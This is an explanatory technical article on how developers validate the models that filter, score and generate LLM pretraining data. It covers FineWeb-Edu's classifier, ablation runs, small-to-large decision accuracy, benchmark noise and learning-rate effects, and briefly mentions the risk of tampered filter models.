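# Validating the models that filter, score and generate training data: ablation runs, audits of discarded data and other checks

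## What are auxiliary data models, and how can they fail?

An auxiliary data model is a model that developers use to filter, label, score or generate training data for another model. Large language models train on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from the public web, and no team of people could read more than a tiny fraction of that text. Developers therefore select most of it with software, using hand-written rules for the simple cases and, increasingly, smaller or older models to judge quality. They use other models to rewrite existing documents or produce new ones. Mistakes at this stage affect the training data before the main model's training begins.

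*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, describes an early example, a simple classifier trained to distinguish raw web pages from WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. The developers used it to favour pages that resembled WebText, but kept some that did not. According to *propella-1* (2026), another method has dominated since 2024. A large language model scores a sample of documents, a small classifier learns to reproduce the scores, and a cut-off on the classifier's output determines which documents stay. The template for this method is FineWeb-Edu, a dataset from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets.

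### One page on its way into a corpus

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, a dataset built from web pages collected by Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2007 and publishes a new snapshot every month or two. The April 2024 snapshot held 2.7 billion pages. Hugging Face's technical post *FineWeb* describes how the company processed 96 snapshots. The *FineWeb Datasheet* gives an example of a document that remained after processing: a few sentences about a peanut butter and jam crème brûlée, which Common Crawl collected from a recipe site on 15 October 2021.

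The recipe's web address first could not be on a blocklist of adult sites. Trafilatura then extracted the page's main text, without menus and other boilerplate. Next, fastText, a very small text classifier, gave the recipe a score of 0.949 for being English, well above the cut-off of 0.65. Rules based on counts then removed some documents, such as those where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation or at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters. A deduplication step aimed to find documents that are at least 75% similar, and kept one from each cluster. The text that remained from the 96 snapshots became FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens.

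The pool is the set of candidate documents before filtering, and a filter's retention rate is the share of them it keeps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports both in unusual detail. Its pipeline, which the Allen Institute for AI built for an open family of language models, started with 252.6 billion documents. The rule-based steps kept 38.7 billion, a retention rate of about 15%.

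| Step in Olmo 3's pipeline | Documents removed (billions) | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of web addresses | 2.3 | 0.9% |
| Limits on length | 103.4 | 40.4% |
| Limits on symbols | 56.5 | 22.1% |
| Repetition within a document | 32.1 | 12.5% |
| Removal of boilerplate lines | 7.1 | 2.8% |
| English filter | 6.2 | 2.4% |
| Rules about suspect sentences | 9.3 | 3.7% |
| Quality classifiers | 0.0 | 0.0% |

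(The rows add up to about 3 billion more than the difference between the two totals.) The English filter is again a fastText model, but crude length limits account for nearly half of everything removed. The quality classifiers took a quarter of the processing time but removed nothing, because they only attached scores at this stage. Deduplication then cut the 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

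Olmo 3's developers sorted the surviving documents into 24 topics with 20 quality tiers each and drew more heavily on the higher tiers, rather than applying one cut-off to the scores. In one example that Ettinger and colleagues plot, the bottom 40% of documents drop out and the top 5% appear seven times. A scoring error can therefore put a bad page into the training data several times.

### How Hugging Face built the FineWeb-Edu classifier

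Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*) made FineWeb-Edu by adding one more filter, a quality classifier. This kind of model scores each document for quality or educational value, and developers compare the score with a threshold. To build the classifier, they started with an annotator, a model whose labels developers use directly or to train a model that takes less compute to run. Their annotator, Meta's language model Llama 3 70B, scored 460,000 randomly chosen pages from 0 to 5 (Hugging Face's blog post gives the number as 500,000).

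The prompt tells Llama to score each page by adding up points. A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. The third point is for text that is fit for educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula, and the fifth is for a page perfectly suited to teaching in primary or grade school. Llama had to justify its total in up to 100 words before giving it. The developers chose the school level to keep Llama from favouring highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers.

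Scoring the whole pool this way would have been far too expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling FineWeb-Edu alone, which is less than a tenth of FineWeb, would cost about 46 million dollars with Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. So Penedo and colleagues trained a model to predict Llama's scores. They took an existing embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and left it unchanged. They then fitted a linear regression from those numbers to Llama's scores, using 410,000 of Llama's labels. Running the result over all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on H100 processors.

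The developers rounded each score to a whole number and kept pages that scored 3 or above, a threshold they chose after small training runs. This removed 92% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens. A threshold of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion, about four times as many, so a classifier that scores some kind of page slightly too high or too low can wrongly keep or discard a lot of text.

*From Data to Device* (2026) uses the same recipe for a German model, with Mistral Small in place of Llama. Some developers are more cautious about using models to clean data. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus cleaned mostly by rules, expressly to avoid bias from models, with classifiers used only where rules are not enough.

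### Filters, annotators and generators

A filter is a rule or classifier that decides whether to keep or reject a document. Its mistakes affect only which existing texts reach the corpus. An annotator's mistakes can spread further, because any classifier trained on its labels can learn them. Sometimes rules use the labels directly, without a classifier in between. For Olmo 3's collection of academic PDFs, Google's Gemma 3 models labelled each document for sensitive personal information and document type, and rules then acted on those labels.

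Generators write the training text themselves. For its language model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used the model Qwen3-30B-A3B to rephrase web pages of medium-high quality with five different prompts. This produced 2.1 trillion new tokens, more than all of FineWeb-Edu. Any pattern in the generator's style or content can recur throughout such a collection.

In practice the roles run into each other. Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, describe an IBM dataset for which they trained a classifier on 200,000 examples of good documents. Of these, 190,000 were synthetic textbooks, stories and blog posts from the model Mixtral-8x7B, and the other 10,000 were web pages that a larger Mixtral model had rated highly. One generator and one annotator thus supplied the filter's entire notion of a good document. (IBM combined this classifier with several other filters, partly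 because a single strict classifier tends to throw away around 90% of the data.)

### Random error, systematic bias and targeted tampering

Below, a filter's error means a departure from the developer's own stated criteria. A false rejection is a document that the filter removed even though it meets those criteria. By this definition, a skewed corpus is not by itself a sign of error. For instance, pages about food and recipes make up a smaller share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, as one would expect from a prompt about school curricula.

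Random error has no consistent direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) traces it to ambiguous texts, inconsistent human judgements and chance in a model's output. It does the most harm when good documents are rare. Suppose that 90 pages in 1,000 meet the criteria and that a filter decides wrongly on a random 15% of all pages. It keeps about 77 of the 90 good pages and about 137 of the 910 others, so most of what it keeps is unwanted. But it loses good pages at about the same rate in every subject and style.

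Systematic bias is error in the same direction on the same kind of document. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier trained to separate a set of good examples from ordinary web text. The good examples happened to be shorter, so the classifier came to treat shortness as a sign of quality. In another case, NVIDIA translated web pages into English and ran them through its quality classifiers. The team discovered only after training of Nemotron 3 Nano had begun that some translated advertisements and everyday conversations were getting high scores. An extra filtering pass for the public version of the dataset removed about 10.6% of the tokens.

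High accuracy gives little protection against this kind of failure. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 medical records in which a drug raises the odds of a side effect, with a true effect size of 1.0, and compared three hypothetical annotators. The first mislabelled 15% of the records at random, which gave an estimated effect of 0.62. The second was right 93.6% of the time but missed a quarter of the side effects among patients on the drug and almost none among the rest, which gave 0.37. The third was right 93.8% of the time, with its misses concentrated in the comparison group, which gave 1.43. The third estimate was only slightly further off than the first (by 0.43 against 0.38), and estimating a drug's effect is a different task from choosing documents, but a filter's errors can also be concentrated in one group. A filter that is right on 94% of pages may be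 making most of its mistakes on one dialect or one subject.

Targeted tampering is a deliberate change to an auxiliary data model that alters its decisions only on a narrow class of inputs. Developers often download these models instead of building them; the page for the FineWeb-Edu classifier has shown nearly 1.4 million downloads in a month. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that pre-trained models and third-party datasets can arrive already compromised. According to the OECD's summary, a 2025 taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST also lists poisoning and supply chain attacks, and classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal. That goal distinguishes tampering from bias. An accidental bias tends to show up across many documents, whereas someone who tampers with a filter has reason to keep the affected class small and every general measure of quality normal.

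### Why held-out accuracy misses the annotator's errors

Developers usually first test a classifier on held-out data, meaning labelled pages that were not used to train it. Hugging Face reports an F1 score of 82% on such pages at the threshold of 3. F1 combines precision (the share of kept pages that should have been kept) with recall (the share of pages that should have been kept that the classifier did keep). The model card of Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* gives the full counts for 46,867 pages. The classifier kept 2,679 of the pages that Llama had scored 3 or higher and missed 1,660, a recall of 62%. It also kept 834 that Llama had scored lower, for a precision of 76%. The F1 for the pages to keep is therefore 68%, and the published 82% is close to the average of that figure and the 97% for the pages to reject.

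All of these numbers measure agreement with Llama, because the developers treated its labels as the truth. Llama may have been wrong about some of the 1,660 missed pages, and the small classifier right to reject them.

For keep-or-reject decisions the relation is exact. Let *d* be the share of pages on which classifier and annotator disagree, *e* the share on which the annotator departs from the stated criteria, and *b* the share on which both happen at once. Where both happen, the classifier has landed on the correct answer, so its true error rate is

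*d* + *e* − 2*b*.

Held-out testing measures only *d*, which for FineWeb-Edu is 5.3%. If Llama's decisions were wrong on 10% of pages, the classifier's true error could be from 4.7% to 15.3%. Closer imitation does not remove the annotator's errors, since a perfect copy has *d* = 0 and an error rate of exactly *e*. A classifier that reproduces the annotator's bias scores higher on this test than one that corrects it. In practice, *e* is not zero. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that human annotators scored a selected set of pages 0.77 points lower on average than a Llama annotator did.

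The same test can miss tampering that affects very few inputs. If one page in 100,000 is affected, a random held-out set of 46,867 pages will probably contain none of them. And if the annotator itself was tampered with, the held-out labels will reflect the same tampering.

### Other ways to check

Developers and outside researchers therefore look for evidence that does not rest only on the annotator's labels. In an ablation run, they train two small models that differ in one choice, such as whether a filter was used, and compare them on the same tests. They can repeat some of these comparisons with larger models to check whether the small runs identified the better choice. Human annotators can read samples of kept and rejected documents and count the false rejections. Developers can also train a model on the rejected documents to measure what the filter removed. Running independently built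 classifiers over the same documents shows where they disagree. Researchers can also test a classifier on pairs of documents that differ only in something that should not matter, and measure the flip rate, which is the share of pairs for which its decision changes. Outside auditors can search a published dataset for material that its filters should have caught. For generators, researchers can give a teacher model a known trait, train a student model on its output and test the student for the trait. If developers keep score provenance, a record of the model version, code, prompt and settings behind every score, they can find and redo the scores that a faulty model produced. To check for tampering, they can compare a model's files and its decisions on narrow classes of input with a trusted reference.

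## How does a small training run test a data filter?

An ablation run tests a filter by measuring its effect on a trained model, so it can show that a classifier selects unhelpful pages even if it matches its annotator's judgments perfectly. Ablation runs are also useful because, according to Hugging Face, people cannot always tell which web pages make good training data by reading them.

### The FineWeb procedure

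FineWeb's developers tested almost every choice this way, from text extraction to the FineWeb-Edu classifier. For a filter, the steps are:

1. Process the same web pages twice, once with the filter and once without it.
2. Draw about 28 billion tokens at random from each version.
3. Train a model on each sample, with the same size, architecture, settings and number of steps.
4. Repeat with new random samples and a new seed (the number that fixes a model's random starting weights), so that each version has two models.
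5. Run all four models on the same benchmarks and compare the two average scores.

The models have about 1.8 billion parameters (1.82 billion according to Hugging Face's post, 1.71 billion according to the paper by Penedo and colleagues). A widely used rule says that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed computing budget, and 28 billion tokens is close to that amount for a model of this size. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar run takes 240 hours on one H100 processor. FineWeb's developers trained more than 70 models, which took an estimated 80,000 hours in total, partly because they repeated the most important comparisons with 350 billion tokens.

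Both models train on the same number of tokens, even though the filter leaves less text to draw from. The comparison therefore measures how useful the text is per token but doesn't account for the text thrown away, so developers have to weigh that loss separately. For example, one rule from an older dataset, C4, drops lines that do not end in punctuation. It raised scores on one benchmark more than any other single C4 rule did, but it removed about 30% of all tokens, and Penedo and colleagues left it out.

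Some choices, such as how to deduplicate, need the longer runs because a small sample contains too few duplicates to show an effect. When the developers simulated a dataset in which every document appears 100 times and drew a billion tokens from it, almost every document in the sample was unique. They therefore tested deduplication with 350 billion tokens. They had assumed that removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once would help, but it barely improved on no deduplication, so they switched to deduplicating each snapshot separately.

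### Benchmarks that give a signal early

A model trained this briefly fails many standard tests, and a benchmark cannot show which of two filters is better if every model is guessing. Penedo and colleagues looked for benchmarks whose scores varied little between models trained on different random samples of the same dataset, rose steadily or nearly so during training, and were above random guessing for models of this size.

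Eight benchmarks passed, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The developers cut the longer ones to 1,000 questions so they could test models repeatedly during training.

The choice of benchmarks affects which filter scores best. When Hugging Face compared thresholds for the FineWeb-Edu classifier, a threshold above 3 improved scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning but clearly lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA. A threshold of 3 gave the best average. In the longer run with 350 billion tokens, filtering at 3 raised MMLU from 33% to 37% and ARC from 46% to 57%, with a slight drop on HellaSwag. If the benchmarks had included fewer exam questions, a lower threshold might have had the best average.

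### What the released models allow others to check

Hugging Face published its ablation models, processing code, evaluation set-up and full results. For the 350-billion-token comparisons between datasets, it also released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for every 1,000 training steps. Anyone can run a new benchmark on these models without paying to train them, or see how much a score changes from one checkpoint to the next.

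Penedo and colleagues compared their own models to see which kinds of text the educational filter made harder to predict. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On Wikipedia articles about mathematics and logic, perplexity fell from 12.7 for the FineWeb model to 9.9 for the FineWeb-Edu model. It rose from 12.7 to 15.6 on ordinary web text from C4, from 247 to 575 on tweets in African American English, and from 99 to 192 on a matching set of tweets by white users. An average over eight benchmarks does not show these differences, and harm confined to a very narrow class of documents might not change the average at all.

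The developers' stated criteria explain much of the change, since few tweets teach school subjects. An ablation run can show whether a filter helps or hurts performance on a given test, but not whether the filter followed its criteria.

### How often do small runs pick the right dataset?

FineWeb's developers could not train a large model on every candidate dataset to check whether their small runs had chosen well. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this at a feasible scale. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, which they call data recipes. With three seeds for every combination, this made 1,050 models and took about 820,000 H100 hours. Below the largest size, the second and third runs stop early. The recipes include well-known web datasets and variants that differ only in a quality classifier or its threshold.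 Several use the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

The largest models serve as the answer key. For each pair of recipes, the winner is the one with the higher average score over three seeds at 1 billion parameters. Write *t*(*A*) for recipe *A*'s score at that target size and *s*(*A*) for the score that a small run predicts. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which small and large models agree on the winner:

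decision accuracy = (number of pairs *A*, *B* for which *s*(*A*) − *s*(*B*) and *t*(*A*) − *t*(*B*) have the same sign) / (number of pairs).

The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, and random guessing would get about half of them right. Ranking the recipes with 150-million-parameter models got about 80% right, or roughly 240 pairs. By the usual estimate of training compute (6 × parameters × tokens), each of these models needs about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model, so all 25 together need about half the compute of one large run.

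In many of the 60 or so wrong pairs, the two recipes are probably nearly equal, so choosing the worse one does little harm. But developers often have to choose between two versions of the same filter, which are the comparisons most likely to be close. The target model in DataDecide is also small by current standards. The 80% figure applies to a step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters and is weak evidence about much larger models.

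Magnusson and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method, which is to train models of several sizes on each recipe, fit a curve (a scaling law) to the results and extend it to the target size. In principle, this could detect that one recipe will overtake another at larger scale, which a ranking at a single size cannot. None of the eight versions they tried gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the recipes at one size. The default version's predictions were off by 3.1 points of accuracy on average, which is a large error if two filters differ by one point.

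### Likelihoods can predict better than accuracy

Accuracy is a coarse measure for a weak model because, on a multiple-choice question, it changes only when the model's top choice changes. The probability the model assigns to the correct answer can rise long before that happens. Magnusson and colleagues therefore ranked the small models by this probability and checked whether the ranking predicted accuracy at 1 billion parameters.

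For small models, likelihoods worked better than accuracy on five of the ten benchmarks. They predicted the winner in more than 80% of pairs on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks, using 0.01% of the target's compute, or roughly the compute needed to train a model with 10 million parameters. Small models' accuracy had been almost useless on the programming benchmarks. The advantage of likelihoods shrinks as the small model approaches the target's size, and accuracy then tends to become the better predictor. On two mathematics benchmarks, likelihoods did not help to predict accuracy.

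### Seed noise and the signal-to-noise ratio

Two models trained on the same dataset with different seeds get different scores. In DataDecide, the standard deviation between seeds at 1 billion parameters was as high as 2 points on most benchmarks for some data recipes. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, even when the data are identical.

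Whether this matters depends on how far apart the datasets are. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) defines a signal-to-noise ratio for each benchmark to assess this. The signal is the gap between the best and the worst score among models trained with similar compute, divided by their mean score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores.

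To check whether checkpoints from a single run can substitute for new seeds, the team trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with the training data in different orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between these runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A developer who can do only one run can therefore still get an idea of which benchmarks are noisy.

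MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, show why both parts of the ratio matter. In one comparison their signals were almost the same, at 0.054 and 0.056, but the noise was 0.004 for MMLU and 0.010 for CommonsenseQA. When Heineman and colleagues used models of 150 million parameters to rank the DataDecide recipes, MMLU correctly identified the better recipe in 89% of pairs and CommonsenseQA in 69%.

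Across benchmarks and small model sizes, the signal-to-noise ratio accounts for a little under two thirds of the variation in decision accuracy (R² = 0.626, though a table in the appendix has 0.569). Neither signal nor noise alone predicts much of it.

The table shows some of the results for accuracy and for bits per byte, a likelihood measure of how well the model predicts the text of the correct answer. For Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, "accuracy" means an exact match with that answer. The ratios are for models of 1 billion parameters, and decision accuracy is for the step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters.

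| Benchmark | Ratio, accuracy | Decision accuracy | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 93% | 64.6 | 93% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74% | 14.9 | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89% | 35.9 | 92% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 69% | 41.9 | 66% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 55% | 48.0 | 80% |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 50% | 3.6 | 75% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 51% | 88.6 | 90% |

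The figures for bits per byte make small models look somewhat more predictive than they are, because the team's definition of decision accuracy uses the same measure for small and large models. The 90% for Minerva MATH is how often small models predict which large model will assign the correct solutions a higher likelihood, not which one will solve more problems. The ratio alone is also an unreliable guide, since switching to bits per byte on CommonsenseQA raises it almost eightfold but slightly lowers decision accuracy.

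SocialIQA and WinoGrande are both in FineWeb's set of eight, and at 150 million parameters their accuracy scores are about as useful as a coin toss for this purpose. They may well work better in FineWeb's ablation models, which are more than ten times that size, because a benchmark's usefulness can change a lot with model size. For a 500-problem version of Minerva MATH, the ratio was 0.9 at about 1.5 billion parameters and 4.5 at 7 billion.

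Heineman and colleagues found two other improvements that need little extra compute. Averaging each small and large model's scores over its last five checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. Dropping noisy questions also helped. Using only 16 of MMLU's subjects gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than using the full test. Ten of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios.

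### How small can the small model be?

A proxy model is a small model that developers train to predict how a data choice will affect a much larger one. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing a dataset by training models of several sizes, with a fixed training procedure for each size, and correlated the results with those of models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | H100 hours per run | Correlation with results at 6.9 billion |
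|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 | 0.838 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 | 0.956 |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 | 0.982 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 | |

The set-up in the second row is close to FineWeb's and achieves most of the correlation with about a fifteenth of the compute. But the correlation is based on only ten methods, and a few very good or very bad ones can make it high even if similar methods in the middle change rank.

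Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested smaller proxy models in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models on ten datasets, six drawn from single sources such as Wikipedia and four built with automatic selection methods, and compared the models' losses (a measure of prediction error) on six test sets. Ranking the datasets by the losses of models with 57 million parameters generally gave much the same order as using models with 760 million, which took 175 times as much compute to train. This held even on tests where the small models' answers were no better than random guesses, which fits DataDecide's finding that likelihoods become informative before accuracy does.

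The agreement has limits. Models of 40 million parameters, with 370 times less compute than the largest ones, still tracked them well on four test sets but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests. The team also used proxies for a harder job, estimating the value of individual training examples and choosing a training set from them. The benefit of this selection began to shrink once the proxy had about a quarter of the final model's compute, although the selected data still beat a random selection. The correlations between small and large models may also be too optimistic for a choice between two similar filters, because Wikipedia differs from other sources far more than one version of a web filter differs from the next.

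All these comparisons also depend on training settings that suit both datasets. Changing the learning rate can change which dataset ranks higher, and some datasets overtake others as model size increases.

### A worked example: a difference of 0.8 points

Suppose a model trained with filter A scores 0.8 points higher than one trained with filter B, and the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point for both filters. The variances of the two scores add up, so with one run per filter, the standard error of the difference is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 points. With three runs per filter, each average has a variance of 1/3, and the standard error is √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.82 points. The 95% interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

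| Runs per filter | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for A minus B | Chance of a gap this large if the filters are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | −2.0 to 3.6 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.82 | −0.8 to 2.4 | 33% |
| 13 | 0.39 | 0.03 to 1.6 | 4% |

One run each gives almost no evidence about which filter is better, because two equally good filters would differ by at least 0.8 points more than half the time. Three runs each are still not enough to conclude that A is better, but they make it unlikely that A is worse by more than 0.8 points. That may be all a developer needs to know if A is cheaper or keeps more text. If the filters are otherwise equal, A is the better bet, but the developer should not report it as an improvement.

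A developer needs about 13 runs per filter before the interval around an observed gap of 0.8 points excludes zero. That holds only if the standard deviation is known. If the developer estimates it from the same six runs, three per filter, and again gets 1 point, the interval widens to about −1.5 to 3.1 points.

Comparing many filters at once makes the problem worse, because the highest score is probably partly due to luck. Penedo and colleagues tested 16 hand-written rules, and their average scores ranged from 42.03% to 42.93%. The three rules they adopted scored 42.85%, 42.78% and 42.65%. They did not use the top scorer, a variant of a rule about line length. They averaged two runs per rule but published no error bars. If all 16 rules were equally good and each average had a standard error of only 0.25 points, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.9 points.

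The true standard error could be smaller than that, since an average over eight benchmarks varies less than a single score. But the published scores do not show that any one of the three rules is better than the rules the developers rejected. The evidence for the three together is stronger. They raised the average score by about 1 point in the short runs, and the developers then compared the dataset with and without them in new runs of 350 billion tokens, where the filtered version again scored higher. The new runs add evidence because a lucky score in the short runs would give the rules no advantage in them.

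## When do small training runs mislead about a filter?

Repeating a small run with new seeds makes the comparison more precise, but it cannot remove an error that all the runs share. For example, the training settings may happen to suit one of the datasets better. A filter that helps a small model may also help a large one less, or even harm it. And a benchmark score can rise for reasons that have little to do with the quality the developers wanted.

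### Training settings can favour one dataset

Developers usually train every model in a comparison with the same settings, to keep it fair. The most important setting here is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that in practice, the team training the full-size model tunes its settings to the winning dataset. That team therefore wants to know which dataset gives the best model when each is trained with settings that suit it, and a comparison at one fixed learning rate may not show this.

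In one experiment, Wang and colleagues compared two versions of DCLM, the web dataset from the DataComp-LM project. The standard version drops a page if repeated five-word sequences make up more than 15% of its characters. The stricter version sets this limit at 8% and similarly lowers the limits for longer sequences. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on each version, using three seeds and two similar learning rates that a practitioner might reasonably choose. At the lower rate, the standard version gave a lower loss on held-out text and a higher average on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both. A developer who tried only one of the rates would have seen the two measures agree and had no reason to doubt the result.

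Wang and colleagues explain how this can happen by looking at a single training step. Let *g* be the gradient of the training loss (the direction in which it rises fastest) and *v* the gradient of the loss on validation text. Let *H* be the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss, which describes how that loss curves. With a learning rate of η, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

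−η(*v* · *g*) + (η²/2) *g*ᵀ*Hg*.

The first term is large if learning from the training text also helps on the validation text. The second term is the part of that benefit lost to curvature, because a long step can overshoot. It grows with the square of the learning rate, so it has little effect when steps are very short but can determine the ranking when they are longer.

Some invented numbers show how the ranking can flip. Suppose *v* · *g* is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.9 for dataset B, while *g*ᵀ*Hg* is 8 for A and 4 for B. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step lowers the validation loss by 0.0096 with A and 0.0088 with B, so A looks better. At 0.1, the reductions are 0.06 and 0.07, so B looks better. The ranking changes at a learning rate of 0.05. Both terms change over the thousands of steps in a real run, so the formula explains why rankings can flip but does not predict when they will.

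### A very small learning rate as a remedy

Developers could tune the settings separately for each dataset, but that takes many runs. Wang and colleagues instead suggest training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, and ranking the datasets by validation loss. The resulting models are poor because they learn so slowly, but the second-order term has little influence on how the datasets rank. The team also proved that for random-feature models, a much simpler kind of network, two datasets will very probably rank in the same order as their best achievable losses if the network is wide enough and the learning rate is low enough.

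Tests of the method covered 23 data recipes: ten mixtures from the Pile (a collection of text from many sources), three well-known web datasets, six blends of pages that a filter had rated as better or worse, and four versions of DCLM with stricter rules on repetition. The target models had up to 1 billion parameters, and the team tuned each model's settings to its dataset. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

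At the usual learning rates, the small models' rankings had a correlation below 0.75 with those of a tuned model of 774 million parameters (a correlation of 1 means the same order). At rates below 10⁻⁴, the correlation was above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model. For the largest target, which had 1 billion parameters, a very low rate raised the correlation above 0.95. That rate is 10⁻⁵ in the paper's text but 10⁻⁶ in the caption of the figure showing the comparison. Both are in the recommended range, so the discrepancy matters little in practice.

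Of these recipes, the six blends come closest to testing an auxiliary data model. A simple language model trained on Wikipedia had scored web pages by perplexity. Between 50% and 100% of each blend was pages with low or medium perplexity, and the rest was high-perplexity pages, which a developer would normally discard. When Wang and colleagues trained models of 1 billion parameters at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻³, the blend with 70% low- or medium-perplexity pages looked best. After tuning, its loss was more than 0.05 higher than that of the 50% blend, which had the most high-perplexity pages. A developer who had tested only at 3 × 10⁻³ would therefore have filtered too strictly. Runs at rates below 10⁻³ ranked the blends correctly.

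A low learning rate also reduces the variation between seeds, and in one test the ranking was reliable after about 27% of the training steps. But the evidence covers only target models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained on each document once. The main validation text and ten of the 23 recipes also come from the Pile, which may make the recipes easier to rank. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a run at a very low learning rate mostly measures how similar the training text is to the validation text, so a badly chosen validation set would make the wrong filter look better. They also point out that DataDecide trained all its recipes with fixed settings, so its decision accuracy of about 80% describes agreement between small and large models whose settings were not tuned to their data.

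### The best filter can change with scale

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and curated sources. The web text came from FineWeb-Edu, DCLM or RefinedWeb, which is cleaned mostly by rules. Compared with RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy on natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another) by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 points at 1 billion. The reversal was smaller but still present after instruction fine-tuning.

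Some of this swing could be noise, because nine mixtures leave only a few models for each source of web text. The inference benchmarks also behaved oddly at the smaller size. On MNLI, for example, the mixtures that did better before fine-tuning tended to do worse afterwards (a correlation of −0.34). FineWeb-Edu's lead on science questions was steadier, at 2.1 points for the smaller size and 2.5 for the larger. A developer who tested only on science would have made the same decision at both sizes and missed any harm to inference.

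Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, looked for a regular relationship between scale and the best strictness. Their filter, BETR, ranks web pages by their similarity to examples from the training sets of benchmarks. They kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of tokens in a pool called Nemotron-CC, and trained models on each version with budgets up to roughly 10²² FLOPs (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute). The strictest filter was best for small budgets, but looser ones overtook it as compute increased. The fitted law is

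*F* = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25,

where *F* is the best percentage of tokens to keep and *C* is the training compute in FLOPs. Sixteen times as much compute doubles the share worth keeping.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Best share to keep, by the fitted law |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁰ (about one FineWeb ablation run) | 5% |
| 10²² | 13% |
| 10²³ | 22% |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 100% |

If the same law held for other filters, the best threshold in FineWeb's short ablation runs would be about four times too strict for a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs. Comparing thresholds in training runs of two or three sizes would at least show whether the best threshold gets stricter or looser as the runs get larger.

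The last two rows of the table are extrapolations beyond the experiment, and the final one is not a serious forecast. Mizrahi and colleagues note that a different curve might fit better as the share approaches 100%. The law also assumes that developers increase model size and training text together in the most efficient proportion. When the team kept model size fixed and trained for longer, as developers often do to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, the best threshold loosened much more slowly.

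### When no filter beats every filter

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | Tokens left | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 340 million |
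| Limits on repetition | 45.3% | 300 million |
| English classifier | 28.2% | 190 million |
| RefinedWeb rules, including the three above | 13% | 87 million |
| RefinedWeb rules, deduplication and DCLM's quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

They then trained models of several sizes on each version for different numbers of steps, and compared the lowest loss each dataset could reach with any amount of compute. They averaged the loss over three kinds of text: ordinary web pages, educational pages from FineWeb-Edu, and synthetic articles. For models with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered pool seemed unlikely ever to catch up with four of the five filtered versions, but for models with 330 million or more, it beat all five after enough training. The lowest loss came from training the largest model in this comparison, with 1 billion parameters, on the unfiltered pool.

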